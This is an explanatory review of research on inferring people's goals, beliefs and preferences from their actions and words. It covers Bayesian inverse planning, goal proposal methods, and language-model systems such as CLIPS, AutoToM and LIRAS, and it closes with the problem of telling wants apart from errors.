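*Goals as Reward-Producing Programs* (Davidson, Todd and colleagues, 2024) started from goals that people made up. Participants explored a virtual version of a child's bedroom full of toys, and each invented a single-player game with a scoring system. The researchers translated 98 of these games by hand into a specialised programming language. Each program takes a record of what a player did and returns a score.

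One participant's game was to throw a block from the rug onto the desk without leaving the rug or breaking anything on the desk. Whether a block on the desk earns points depends on how it got there, so this game can't be represented by a reward function based only on where things are now, but it can be represented by a program that uses the whole record of play.

The games shared many parts. Davidson and colleagues counted 126 kinds of structure, ignoring which objects were involved, and the five most common made up nearly half of all occurrences. But 63 of the 126 appeared only once. An observer who built a list of goals from past examples would therefore keep encountering goals that were not on it.

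To generate new games, the researchers trained a function to score the real games above randomly corrupted versions of them. The function used 89 features of a program, such as its size and whether its parts related to one another. An evolutionary search then altered and recombined games, keeping the best one in each of many categories. Sampling games directly from the grammar worked much worse.

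A second group of 100 people rated real and generated games without knowing which were which. Generated games in categories that also contained a real game got ratings that didn't differ significantly from those of real games on any of seven measures. Generated games in categories with no real game scored about 1.4 points lower than real games for human-likeness on a five-point scale. The generator was therefore less convincing when its games were unlike the human examples, which is where an observer would most need help thinking of goals.

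Davidson and colleagues suggest using such programs as a prior for inferring goals, but haven't tested this. They also point out that it isn't obvious how to write an abstract goal such as "I want to do well in school" as a program. Many things people value are at least as abstract.

### Letting the actions suggest the goal

People don't seem to consider every possible goal when they watch someone act. If a friend boils a kettle, tea comes to mind at once. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues built this idea into open-ended SIPS, which uses the subgoals an agent has already achieved to suggest complete goals. They tested it on Block Words without giving the observer a list of words.

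After each action, the algorithm goes through these steps:

1. Propose N new goals, given the latest state and action.
2. Work out how an agent with each new goal would have acted from the beginning, and give the goal a weight.
3. Multiply the weight of each older goal by the probability of the latest action under that goal.
4. Resample the whole collection down to N particles, and merge any duplicates by adding their weights.

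The weight of a new goal g is

weight = P(g) × P(actions so far | g) / Q(g)

where Q(g) is the probability of proposing g. Dividing by Q(g) prevents a goal from seeming likely just because it comes to mind easily.

In Block Words, the proposal works like autocomplete. It normally takes the tower the agent has just added to and completes it using a model of which letters tend to follow which in English. If that tower doesn't look like part of a word, the proposal checks whether the agent was moving a block to reach one underneath. If not, it picks another tower.

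Suppose an agent puts "i" on top of "n" and "k", so that the tower reads "ink" from top to bottom. The word "pink" comes to mind. Then the agent puts "t" on top of "p". The tower still reads "ink", so autocomplete would suggest "pink". But an agent who wanted to spell "pink" would now have to take the "t" off before using the "p", so the move makes little sense for that goal.

Some invented numbers show how the weights handle this. Suppose the "t" had been on an "h", and the observer is considering "pink" and "think", which have equal priors and explain the first few actions equally well. The proposal generates "pink" 40% of the time and "think" 10% of the time. There are then about four times as many "pink" particles, but each has a quarter of the weight, so the two words are equally probable. Now the agent moves the "t" onto the "p". This is a reasonable way to free the "h", so suppose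 the move has a probability of 0.5 if the word is "think", but only 0.02 if it is "pink". The probability of "pink" falls from 0.5 to about 0.04, and resampling will probably remove it.

### Does it guess as people do?

The researchers showed 16 Block Words scenarios to 100 people, each of whom saw eight. Participants knew only that the goal was an English word of three to eight letters that the blocks could spell. As the stacking went on, they typed guesses and could delete earlier ones. The dictionary contained 145 to 807 possible words, depending on the scenario.

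Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared open-ended SIPS with exact inference, which scored every word in the dictionary, and with guessing alone, which used the proposals without checking whether they explained the agent's actions. The similarity measure divides the overlap between two probability distributions by the total area they cover, so it is 1 when they are identical and 0 when they have no word in common. The accuracy column gives the average probability assigned to the true word.

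| Method | Similarity to people | Accuracy | Seconds per action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended SIPS, 2 particles | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| Open-ended SIPS, 50 particles | 0.34 | 0.18 | 0.95 |
| Exact inference | 0.31 | 0.15 | 7.31 |
| Guessing alone, 2 to 50 particles | 0.30–0.32 | 0.14–0.15 | 0.003 or less |

Across all particle counts, open-ended SIPS scored between 0.33 and 0.36 for similarity to human guesses. Its lead over the alternatives is small, and the researchers had tuned the models to match these same guesses. Two random halves of the participants had a similarity of 0.44, so the best model is still short of what is possible.

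The clearest evidence that people reason about plans comes from scenarios like "pink", which the researchers designed so that a later action would make an obvious guess irrational. Both people and open-ended SIPS were considerably more accurate on these than guessing alone. People also had trouble letting go of a misleading first impression. In one scenario, the early moves suggested "atom" and "custom", and people continued to favour these words after later evidence counted against them. The model made the same mistake with two particles but tended to avoid it with more.

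The approximation was more accurate than exact inference, which gives the right answer only relative to its assumptions about which words are likely. The researchers chose the words themselves, and most of their words probably continued an existing tower, which is the kind of word the proposals favour. When an algorithm doesn't propose some words, their probability is shared among the words it has proposed, which helps if the true word is one of those.

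Inference with two particles took about a ninetieth of the time that exact inference took, but the results varied a lot between runs. The standard deviation of the true word's probability was 0.22, compared with 0.05 for 50 particles.

Participants found Block Words open-ended, but the researchers had a finite dictionary and could compute the exact answer. This makes the task a useful test, because they could check what the sampling missed. An observer in a kitchen could not make the same check, having no complete list of possible goals.

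### Inferring a program from a few demonstrations

*Rational Inverse Reasoning* (Zandonati, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling, 2025) applies a similar idea to robots that learn tasks from one to three demonstrations. Each hypothesis is a Python program that takes a description of the scene and returns a task for the robot's planner. A small grammar defines the tasks the planner accepts: achieve some conditions, carry out tasks in order, or keep a condition true throughout. Because the program can sort, count and branch, a single program for "put the utensils in the pot in order of size" works for any number of utensils.

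A model trained on images and text takes the demonstrations as input and generates a set of candidate programs. The system discards any program whose task the demonstrator didn't complete. For each remaining program, the planner works out different ways of doing the task, and the system scores the program by comparing them with what the demonstrator did. A detour is evidence of an extra subgoal only if a more direct route was available. The system then returns the scores to the model, along with notes on what went wrong, and the model revises its programs. The simulated experiments used three rounds of this process.

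The scoring also favors specific programs. Suppose a demonstrator keeps a mug upright while moving it to a coaster, and only 2% of the easy ways of moving it would have kept it upright. The demonstration is then about 50 times as probable if keeping the mug upright was part of the task.

The researchers created 35 simulated tasks, such as moving the largest triangle to the top right and the other triangles to the bottom left. After three demonstrations, the system succeeded on 59% of new layouts for the 25 simpler tasks, compared with 22% for a version in which the model revised its own programs without the planner's scores. On the ten tasks that required conditions, counting or ordering, the figures were 24% and 14%. On four longer tasks with a real robot arm, the system inferred an equivalent program for three. Plans based on its programs succeeded in 57% of new scenes after three demonstrations,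 compared with 10% without the planner's scores. Four tasks are too few to estimate success rates precisely, but using the planner's scores made a large difference.

This isn't full Bayesian inference, as Zandonati and colleagues acknowledge. Open-ended SIPS divides by the probability of proposing each goal, whereas their system only compares the programs in its current pool. Their system also can't infer a task that the demonstrator never completed. If someone holds a mug over a coaster and then puts it down elsewhere, the system assigns zero probability to every program that involves putting the mug on the coaster. The researchers accepted this restriction to make scoring fast, but it removes one of the main advantages of inverse planning. The original SIPS could infer which gem an agent wanted even after the agent had wasted its only key.

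### What if nobody thinks of the right goal?

Like the samplers that search for program paths, all these methods give no weight to a goal that the proposal never generates. Suppose the correct probabilities are 0.5 for "chump", 0.3 for "jump" and 0.2 for "hump". An observer who never thinks of "chump" will report 0.6 for "jump" and 0.4 for "hump", with no sign that half the probability is missing.

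One of the Block Words scenarios came close to this. The word was "chump", but the researchers arranged the moves so that "jump" and "hump" would seem likely. Most participants didn't think of "chump" until the last step, and open-ended SIPS with two particles didn't infer it until then either. Exact inference gave it a noticeable probability two steps earlier. The sampler failed because it so rarely proposed the word. The word's low prior doesn't explain the failure, since exact inference used the same prior.

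More particles help, but only gradually. If the proposal produces a word once in 1,000 tries, two particles over 12 steps have a 98% chance of missing it, and 50 particles still have a 55% chance. Agreement among the particles may only mean that they came from the same proposal.

*Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy* (Zurek, Bobu and colleagues, 2021) shows how a missing goal can mislead a robot that helps people. In the paper's simulation, a person steers a robot arm towards an object while the robot infers the target and takes over part of the steering. When the person headed for a target the robot didn't know about, the probability it assigned to one of its two known targets quickly rose to almost 1. This happened because one known target explained the movement much better than the other, though neither explained it well. A robot that relied on this inference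 would have taken full control and moved towards the wrong object.

### Can an observer tell that a goal is missing?

One possible check is to add a "none of these" hypothesis, which needs a prior and a likelihood. The likelihood is hard to specify because the observer has to say how someone with an unknown goal would behave. A simple choice is to make every action equally likely.

Suppose the observer's list contains only the café and the doughnut shop, but the walker is going to the library. The walker takes ten steps, each with a probability of 0.15 if the goal is the café and 0.05 if it is the doughnut shop. With equal priors on the two shops, the observer favors the café by about 59,000 to one. If the observer instead gives "none of these" a prior of 0.1, splits the rest equally between the two shops, and assumes that an unknown goal makes each of four directions equally likely, "none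 of these" ends up with a probability of 0.97.

The check fails if the library is just past the café on the same street. Each step might then have a probability of 0.8 under the café hypothesis, which would be favored over "none of these" by more than 100,000 to one until the walker passed the café door. An observer can notice a missing goal only when the person does something that the listed goals explain badly.

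Zurek and colleagues avoid choosing a likelihood for the unknown goal by measuring how well each known goal fits on its own. For each goal they estimate the β that best explains the movement:

β = t × k / (2 × (λ + excess cost))

Here t is the number of time steps, k is the number of dimensions in which the robot moves, and λ is a constant from the prior on β. The excess cost is how much worse the movement so far is than the best route to that goal, assuming the person continues as efficiently as possible. If we ignore λ, ten steps in two dimensions with an excess cost of 1 give a β of 10, while an excess cost of 20 gives 0.5. If β is below a threshold for every goal, the robot concludes that the person's goal is not on its list, gives the person full control, and asks for demonstrations of the new task.

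In a study with 11 users, this worked about as well as a standard method when the robot knew the target. When the robot didn't know the target, people made smaller errors and pressed fewer keys than with the standard method, which pulled them towards the wrong place. But someone has to choose the threshold, which requires some idea of how erratic people normally are. The researchers note that a very clumsy user pursuing a known goal could look like someone with a new one.

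A richer set of goals makes this kind of check less sensitive. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, warn that a more expressive set of hypotheses is more likely to contain a wrong one that explains the person's behaviour with only a little noise. A grammar with infinitely many goals is an extreme case. They expect the observer would need much more input, and more varied input, to rule out every wrong goal.

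Another precaution is to draw some proposals directly from the grammar, so that every goal it can express has a chance of being proposed. If one proposal in ten came from the walker's grammar, its longer goal would appear, on average, at least once in about 65,000 proposals. This guarantees that the sampler will find the goal eventually, but not that it will do so in a useful amount of time. It also doesn't help with goals that the grammar can't express.

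Developers can also test an observer by removing the true goal from its list of options. *WoRD* (2026), which presents a method for recognising where an agent is heading, reports 200 such trials. Any confidence was misplaced because every remaining destination was wrong, and the new method was less confident than the others tested. Making the list longer can also cause errors. In another test, adding six irrelevant destinations lowered the method's accuracy by 18 percentage points.

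### Asking the person

An observer who can talk to the person can learn about possible goals from the conversation instead of having to imagine them all. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to add goals to a list and remove them as the conversation proceeds. For example, the list changes if a shopper who starts with "buy cake ingredients" later mentions that the cake should contain no dairy. Ma and colleagues say that exact inference is intractable in this setting, and they don't claim that their method converges to the right answer.

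Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2025), in *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration*, combine conversation with observed actions. Their robot helps someone cook, and a language model suggests dishes that fit what the person has said and done. In 967 simulated sessions, the robot's top guess was right 57.5% of the time when it could not ask questions and between 75% and 79% of the time when it could. It needed about two questions per session. The simulated cooks never made mistakes, so the task was easier than helping a real cook.

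The robot asks a question when its uncertainty about the dishes it has thought of is great enough to justify interrupting the person. If it is confidently wrong because the right dish isn't on its list, it has no reason to ask. Even when it does ask, "Do you want red or white sauce?" won't reveal that the person is making soup. With an occasional open question, such as "What are you making?", the robot could learn about a dish it hadn't considered. This depends on whether the person can put the goal into words, which is easier for a pasta dish than for most of what people care about.

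## Can language models write the model of the person?

In the methods described so far, programmers decided what the human model would contain, even when a language model suggested the goals. SIPS, for instance, needed an exact map, the effect of every action and a heuristic suited to each puzzle. Nobody could specify all of this by hand for every kitchen and office. Language models have learned from a vast amount of text about what people do and why, so researchers have begun to let them decide more of what the human model contains.

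A language model can do three jobs for the observer. It can score a hypothesis by estimating how probable a remark or an action would be if the hypothesis were true. It can propose hypotheses, as in Rational Inverse Reasoning. And it can write the model of the person, including which variables exist and how they depend on one another. A bad score gives a hypothesis the wrong weight, and a hypothesis that nobody proposes gets no weight. An error in the model of the person can lead the observer to the wrong answer even if the inference is perfect.

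### From a story to a posterior

*AutoToM* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model for all three jobs. It answers questions that test theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe and want. In one example, a florist called Kavya sees fresh roses in her shop. A monkey then damages them without her knowledge, and she starts arranging them into a bouquet. The question is whether Kavya believes the roses are fresh.

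The language model first picks out the facts, which are that the roses are damaged and that Kavya is arranging them. It then proposes a minimal model with two hidden variables, what Kavya observed and what she believes. Written as a program, the model is roughly:

```
saw = sample(noticed or missed the damage)
belief = sample(fresh or damaged, given saw)
return belief
```

This program ignores what Kavya does, so it can't tell whether she noticed the damage, and the probability that she believes the roses are fresh is 0.50. AutoToM decides whether a model is good enough by calculating its utility:

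U = −H − 0.02 × (number of hidden variables)

H is the entropy of the answer, a measure of uncertainty that is 0 when one answer is certain and 0.693 when two answers are equally likely. The first model has a utility of −0.693 − 0.04 = −0.733, just below the threshold of −0.693. AutoToM therefore extends it:

```
saw = sample(noticed or missed the damage)
belief = sample(fresh or damaged, given saw)
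goal = sample(goals the language model proposed)
observe(arranges the roses, given belief and goal)
return belief
```

The language model estimates each of these probabilities. Someone who wants to make a beautiful bouquet is unlikely to use roses that she believes are damaged, so the probability that Kavya believes they are fresh rises to 0.97. By Bayes' rule, her action was about 32 times as probable if she believed the roses were fresh as if she believed they were damaged. The utility is now −0.195, and AutoToM stops.

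If extra variables don't help enough, AutoToM adds an earlier time step. It starts from the most recent action because that is often sufficient. In another example, a man who wants salmon searches a kitchen and, after 22 other actions, is about to open the microwave. From that last action alone, AutoToM assigns a probability of 0.998 that he thinks the salmon is in there.

AutoToM can choose among 30 structures at each time step, so three steps allow 27,000 combinations. It repeatedly makes whichever single addition raises the utility most, instead of comparing every combination.

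### Scoring what people say

*Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) uses the language model only for scoring. Its system, Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Plan Search (CLIPS), assists a person in a two-player version of Doors, Keys & Gems. The person might ask for "the red key" when there are three red keys, and the assistant has to work out which one would help.

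The human model is a probabilistic program written by the researchers. In each run, it does the following:

1. It draws a goal and plans what both players should do to reach it.
2. It chooses the person's next action from this plan, with Boltzmann noise.
3. If the person speaks, it looks ahead in the plan, picks a few important actions at random and combines them into a formal command, such as "hand over key 1, which is red".
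4. It uses a language model to turn the command into ordinary English.

To score what the person actually said, the observer adds up the ways in which the plan could have led to those words:

P(words | plan) = Σ P(words | command) × P(command | plan)

Suppose that reaching the yellow gem requires a red key from the assistant, while reaching the blue gem requires a red key and a blue key, and the person is equally likely to mention either key. If the language model gives "Can you pass me the red key?" a probability of 0.02 given a red-key command and practically zero given a blue-key command, the request has a probability of 0.02 under the yellow goal and 0.01 under the blue one. Both numbers are small because any particular sentence is improbable, but only their ratio matters, and the request is twice as probable under the yellow goal. CLIPS multiplies this ratio by the evidence from the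 person's movements.

The assistant leaves its own actions out of this calculation. Otherwise, it might treat having stood still as evidence that the person's goal requires no help.

CLIPS then picks the action with the lowest expected cost, averaged over the goals to which it still assigns some probability. In one test puzzle, the person asks the assistant to unlock a red door. There are two red doors, and only one leads to both the blue gem and the green gem. Suppose the person's goal is the blue gem with probability 0.6 and the green gem with probability 0.4. If opening the shared door leaves 7 steps to either gem, its expected cost is 7. If opening the other door leaves 5 steps to the blue gem and 15 to the green one, its expected cost is 9. The assistant therefore opens the shared door, even though the other door would be better for the more likely goal.

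The researchers wrote 30 puzzles with four gems each and compared CLIPS with 100 people and with GPT-4V, a 2023 model that accepts images. The help column gives the share of the chosen forms of help that were right.

| Observer | Probability given to the true goal | Help that was right | Correlation with people's goal judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.67 | 0.83 | – |
| CLIPS | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
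| CLIPS, words only | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.74 |
| CLIPS, actions only | 0.31 | 0.43 | 0.15 |
| GPT-4V | 0.29 | 0.39 | 0.10 |

GPT-4V did little better than guessing, though the comparison isn't quite even, because people watched an animation of each puzzle while GPT-4V saw only the last frame. The benefit of combining words with actions is clearer. It appeared again in 25 simulated household tasks, where CLIPS gave the true goal a probability of 0.63 using both, compared with 0.37 from words alone and 0.25 from actions alone.

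CLIPS scores every possible goal, which would take too long if there were many. It also never asks questions. Its rule for choosing how to help doesn't count what the assistant could learn from an action, so it would treat a question as a wasted turn.

### Scoring what people do

CLIPS uses a planner to score actions, but a language model can score them too. Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning*, tested this on MMToM-QA, which has 600 questions about videos and descriptions of people looking for things in a simulated flat. For each pair of hypotheses about the person's goal and belief, their system compares, step by step, how probable the person's actions are under each hypothesis.

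Large language models know more about the world, while a small one is cheaper to train on this particular task. The system combines them by having the small model adjust the large one's probabilities:

P(action) ∝ P(action | large) × P(action | small, trained) / P(action | small, untrained)

Suppose the large model gives opening the fridge a probability of 0.3 and opening the microwave 0.7, and that training raised the small model's probability for the fridge from 0.2 to 0.4 and lowered its probability for the microwave from 0.8 to 0.6. Multiplying each of the large model's probabilities by the ratio of the small model's new probability to its old one gives 0.6 for the fridge and 0.525 for the microwave. After rescaling so that the two sum to 1, the fridge has a probability of 0.53.

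The system answered 81.3% of the questions correctly, compared with 76.7% for the best earlier method and 93.0% for people. Without the special training, the same kind of inference scored 65.2% with a language model of 8 billion parameters and 69.4% with one of 405 billion. Making the model 50 times larger helped much less than training it to judge this sort of action. But the training videos came from the same household simulator as the test, so the result may not carry over to other settings.

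### Letting the system choose the variables

BIP-ALM, the earlier method that scored 76.7%, also combines a language model with inverse planning, but its human model has a fixed structure designed for one person looking for an object. AutoToM can change the structure of its human model to suit the question. Zhang, Jin and colleagues compared these methods on MMToM-QA, on MuMA-ToM, a test about people interacting with one another, and on three other tests. AutoToM used GPT-4o, a language model from 2024. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

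| Method | One person searching | People interacting | Average of five tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 44.0 | 63.6 | 63.4 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro alone | 50.8 | 62.2 | 65.8 |
| BIP-ALM | 76.7 | 33.9 | – |
| AutoToM, one fixed structure | 79.8 | 50.8 | 72.0 |
| AutoToM | 75.5 | 81.4 | 80.9 |
| AutoToM, structure chosen by hand | 79.8 | 84.0 | 82.7 |

A fixed structure works well only when it fits the situation. AutoToM scores about four points lower than the fixed structure on the search questions, which that structure fits, but about 30 points higher on the questions about interaction. AutoToM's average is close to what the researchers got by choosing the structure themselves.

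Explicit inference helps more on some questions than on others. On BigToM, the test that includes the florist, AutoToM scored 86.9%, barely above the 86.3% that Gemini 2.0 Pro scored alone. Explicit inference helps most when the question depends on a long series of actions. Even then, AutoToM's answers to the search questions were much more accurate about beliefs (88.7%) than about goals (62.3%).

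### Writing the model from a description

AutoToM selects variables from a predefined set, but a language model can also write code for a situation the programmer never considered. The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (2023), an early system of this kind, used a language model to translate a description of a situation into code, then used a Bayesian planner to infer the person's goal.

*Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2025) added images. Its system, LIRAS, reads the rules of a game and writes a description of the world that a planner can use, including what each action does, and a model of the player, including possible goals, beliefs and costs. It examines the picture one grid square at a time to find where everything is. An extended version of SIPS then does the inference.

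The researchers used Gemini 2.0 Flash, a small and cheap model, for all the reading and writing. They compared LIRAS with three alternatives: Gemini answering directly, Gemini writing the code but then answering without running the inference, and OpenAI's reasoning model o3. The figures are correlations with people's average judgements. In the first situation, a student looks for a food truck, and in the second, an astronaut crosses different kinds of terrain. The rest are versions of the keys puzzle with different rules.

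| Judgement | Gemini alone | Code without inference | o3 | LIRAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student's beliefs | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.52 | 0.80 |
| Student's desires | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Astronaut's rewards | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.87 |
| Astronaut's costs | 0.02 | −0.08 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Goal: a key opens one door | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| Goal: a door needs two keys | 0.19 | 0.42 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
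| Goal: keys are reusable | 0.21 | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.75 |
| Goal: a key opens a different colour | 0.12 | −0.11 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| Goal: two players | 0.11 | 0.53 | 0.81 | 0.78 |

Writing the code is not enough for the small model, which had a full description of the situation and still answered poorly until the researchers added a proper inference algorithm. The comparison with o3 is closer. LIRAS does clearly better on the student's beliefs and desires and the astronaut's rewards, but o3 scores slightly higher on three of the nine measures.

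The puzzle with reusable keys shows what the planner contributes. A player walks up and turns right, towards a blue key. If each key opens only one door, people and LIRAS both infer that gem B is the most likely goal, because a player who wanted one of the others would have fetched the closer keys on the left. If keys are reusable, the same path makes A and B about equally likely, because the key on the right can open both of the doors on the way to gem A. The other models mostly still rated B most likely when the rule changed.

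LIRAS needs someone to state the rules. *Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models* (Wong, Collins and colleagues, 2025) studies situations in which the observer has to fill them in. Its system reads a short story about a sports tournament and translates the results and the questions into code. It then writes down relevant background knowledge in English, lists which variables depend on which, and writes a complete WebPPL program. It answers the questions by guessing and checking, as in the walker example.

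The stories involved tug-of-war, canoe racing and biathlon. In the first experiment, 78 people read a full explanation of how strength and effort affected the results. In the second, 80 people got only a brief outline. For the third, the researchers asked other participants to invent comments that would change their predictions, and 20 people judged the extended stories. One comment said that an athlete had taken an energy drink, and the system wrote a program in which the drink multiplied the athlete's pulling strength by 1.3.

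The system's answers generally agreed with people's about as well as two groups of people agreed with each other. It used Llama 3.1 70B and matched people better than that model did on its own, whether or not the model wrote out its reasoning. Its lead was largest in the third experiment, where the comments introduced variables that no programmer had planned for. On the biathlon, the system and the model alone did about equally well.

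Wong and colleagues suspect, from reading some of the answers, that the language model on its own gave too much weight to surprising results. If a fast athlete lost one race to a slow one, the model might rate the two as equally fast, despite all the other results. In a program that includes effort as well as strength, like the tug-of-war program described earlier, an off day can explain the loss.

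### Do newer models still need explicit inference?

Models newer than GPT-4V and GPT-4o are much better at these questions without help. According to *frontier models still lag behind humans at robust belief*, a LessWrong essay, GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro all score above 60 on a strict measure of reasoning about beliefs. The best score in 2023 was GPT-4's 12.3. GPT-5.5 scored 67.4, and people scored 87.5. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have released stronger models since.

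The measure is strict because a language model passes a scenario only if it answers every version of the question correctly. A model that got each of five questions right 92% of the time, with independent errors, would pass only 66% of the scenarios. People performed nearly equally well on every version. Part of the remaining gap is therefore inconsistency, which an explicit model could help reduce because it derives all its answers from the same variables.

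Researchers disagree about how much a model's own written reasoning helps on theory-of-mind tasks. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) finds no consistent advantage for reasoning models, while *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) argues that reasoning makes models more robust.

The evidence that explicit inference adds something to a reasoning model comes mainly from 2025. The final version of *AutoToM*, by Zhang, Jin and colleagues, reports that the method outperforms even large reasoning models. Paper Notes' *AutoToM*, an online summary of that version, gives average scores of 82.4% for AutoToM and 73.9% for OpenAI's o3-mini. AutoToM's lead over o3-mini is about half its lead over GPT-4o. Together with o3's results against LIRAS, this suggests that the advantage of explicit inference shrinks as language models improve. The LessWrong essay tests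 the 2026 models only on their own, so it doesn't show whether they would do better with explicit inference. Wong and colleagues point out that a stronger model would probably write better programs too.

An explicit model is also useful for reasons other than a high score. A person can read the program, see which goals it includes and find out why it gives one a higher probability than the others. An assistant like CLIPS also needs probabilities for several goals to choose help that is safe under all of them.

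### Can the observer trust a language model's probabilities?

An observer's probabilities are well calibrated if, for example, the goals it considers 80% likely turn out to be right 80% of the time. Language models don't necessarily provide such probabilities. For CLIPS, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues chose base models, which are trained only to predict text and not to act as assistants, because their probabilities were more spread out. If a model put nearly all its probability on one polite way of asking for a key, a blunter request would have a probability near zero under every goal, and tiny differences between those probabilities could then determine which goal the observer infers.

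AutoToM gets its probabilities from a language model one at a time, and Zhang, Jin and colleagues report that the model can misjudge them when several hypotheses are similar. Separate answers may also be inconsistent. Suppose a person can take three actions, and the language model gives them probabilities of 0.75, 0.45 and 0.3 if the goal is tea. These add up to 1.5 instead of 1. If the probabilities for coffee add up to 1, the likelihood of tea is inflated by a factor of 1.5 at every step. After ten steps the factor is about 58, which could easily outweigh the evidence from the person's actions.

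One of AutoToM's results fits this worry. When it used every time step instead of choosing the relevant ones, its average accuracy fell from 80.9% to 78.0%. With a correct model, more evidence should help on average. The researchers attribute the loss to distracting information, but small errors accumulating in the likelihoods would have the same effect.

Rescaling fixes the simplest inconsistency, which is action probabilities that don't add up to 1. CLIPS and LIRAS avoid this problem by calculating the probabilities with a planner, and the system that combines large and small language models rescales them. The probabilities can still be inaccurate, but the gain from training in that system suggests that better data can improve them. The final version of *AutoToM* also reports confidence estimates similar to people's, which is encouraging, although people's confidence isn't always well calibrated.

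### What if the program leaves out the variable that matters?

Both LIRAS and the tournament system accept the first complete program that runs, which catches errors in syntax but not in meaning. Wong and colleagues found that their system often misread comments about timing, such as one about an athlete who injured a shoulder and pulled less hard from then on. It handled these correctly only after the researchers gave it ready-made code for "before" and "after". In general, it rearranged ideas from the examples in its prompt well but was poor at inventing new ones.

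AutoToM can add variables only for goals, beliefs, observations and what one person thinks about another. None of these represents a bias, so it cannot discover that a smoker gives in to temptation. It could instead explain the smoking by adding a false belief about its dangers, or confidently conclude that the person wants to smoke. LIRAS likewise assumes that people choose Boltzmann-rationally and that their beliefs agree with what they see.

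In principle, a language model that writes whole programs could do better here. It was trained on a great deal of text about addiction and regret, and the energy drink example shows that such a system can turn an unexpected remark into a new variable. But none of these experiments tested whether it would add temptation to its model of a person if it were told only that they smoke every day, and not that they regret it.

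Programmers leave out important variables too. But someone can read a written program and notice the omission, as the researchers did with the code for the injured shoulder. Omissions are harder to notice if the system writes a new program for every situation and nobody checks the code.

### Choosing a model after seeing the data

AutoToM keeps only one of its possible models of a person, whereas Bayes' rule would require averaging over them. It favors the model that gives the most certain answer, even though that model may be wrong.

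The earlier table of the walker's two paths shows how much this can matter. The noisy path gave a probability of 0.1 that the walker preferred the café, and the short-sighted path gave 0.9. Both answers have an entropy of 0.325, so AutoToM's rule would pick the path with fewer variables, which is the noisy one. The observer would then be 90% confident that the walker preferred doughnuts. The weighted average favours the café at 0.65 because it takes into account that the short-sighted path explains the walk five times as well, which AutoToM's utility doesn't.

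The threshold is also easy to pass. With two possible answers and three hidden variables, AutoToM stops as soon as one answer has a probability of about 0.67. If a simple model gives a wrong answer that probability, the system never tries a better model. But this seems to have done little harm on the five tests, since choosing the structure by hand raised the average by less than two points. Those questions mostly have one clearly correct answer, so a model that gives one answer a high probability has often found the right variables. When several explanations fit someone's behaviour, as with the smoker, a high probability is a much less reliable sign that the model has the right variables.

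The tournament system has a different problem. It reads the results before it writes the program, so the results can influence the prior. If some evidence is four times as probable under one hypothesis as under another, an observer who starts from even odds should reach a probability of 0.8. But if the language model has already shifted the prior to 0.8 because of that evidence, conditioning on it again gives 0.94. The system's agreement with people suggests that such double counting wasn't severe in these stories, but can't rule it out, since people may also count evidence twice.

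Wong and colleagues generated ten programs for each story, as if each came from a different participant, and pooled the answers with equal weight. This represents some uncertainty about the model, but a program that explains the results badly counts as much as one that explains them well. They also found that the ten programs were too similar to reproduce the variety in people's judgements.

An observer could follow Bayes' rule more closely by sampling many programs from the language model before showing it the person's behaviour. The frequency of each structure among the samples would serve as its prior, and running each program would show how well it explains the behaviour. This would take more computation, because the observer would have to run inference for every program, including the many irrelevant ones. It would also work only if the language model could produce some relevant programs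 without seeing the behaviour.

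## Can behaviour alone separate what people want from how they err?

Different combinations of wants and errors can produce exactly the same behaviour. An observer who could predict a person perfectly might therefore still not know what the person wants, even with unlimited computing time, a language model that could propose every relevant program, and a complete record of what the person would do in every possible situation.

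Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) analyse this situation in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* by describing a person as a pair (p, R), where p is the planner and R is the reward function. A pair is compatible with a policy π if p(R) = π, meaning that the planner turns R into π. The observer already knows π in full, so it can't learn more by watching for longer and only has to decide which compatible pair to believe.

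### Three explanations of the same cigarette

Suppose a person can either smoke or abstain, and always smokes. At least three pairs are compatible with this:

| Explanation | Reward for smoking | Reward for abstaining | Planner's rule | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational, with reward R | 1 | 0 | Pick the higher reward | Smoke |
| Anti-rational, with reward −R | −1 | 0 | Pick the lower reward | Smoke |
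| Indifferent, with no reward | 0 | 0 | Smoke, whatever the rewards | Smoke |

An assistant would offer the smoker cigarettes if it believed the first explanation and hide them if it believed the second. People are unlikely to aim for the worst outcome, but someone who wants to quit and gives in to temptation could have the same reward function as the anti-rational smoker, with a more believable planner.

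Behaviour alone cannot rule out any reward function, because for any policy there is a planner that outputs that policy whatever reward function it is given.

The assistant can't play safe either. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, it can lose up to 2 by choosing wrongly for the smoker. If it tosses a coin, it loses 1 on average in the worst case, and if it favours either option, it risks losing more. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem to show more generally that, whatever policy an AI follows, its loss under some reward function is at least half of the largest possible loss.

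### Does a preference for simple explanations help?

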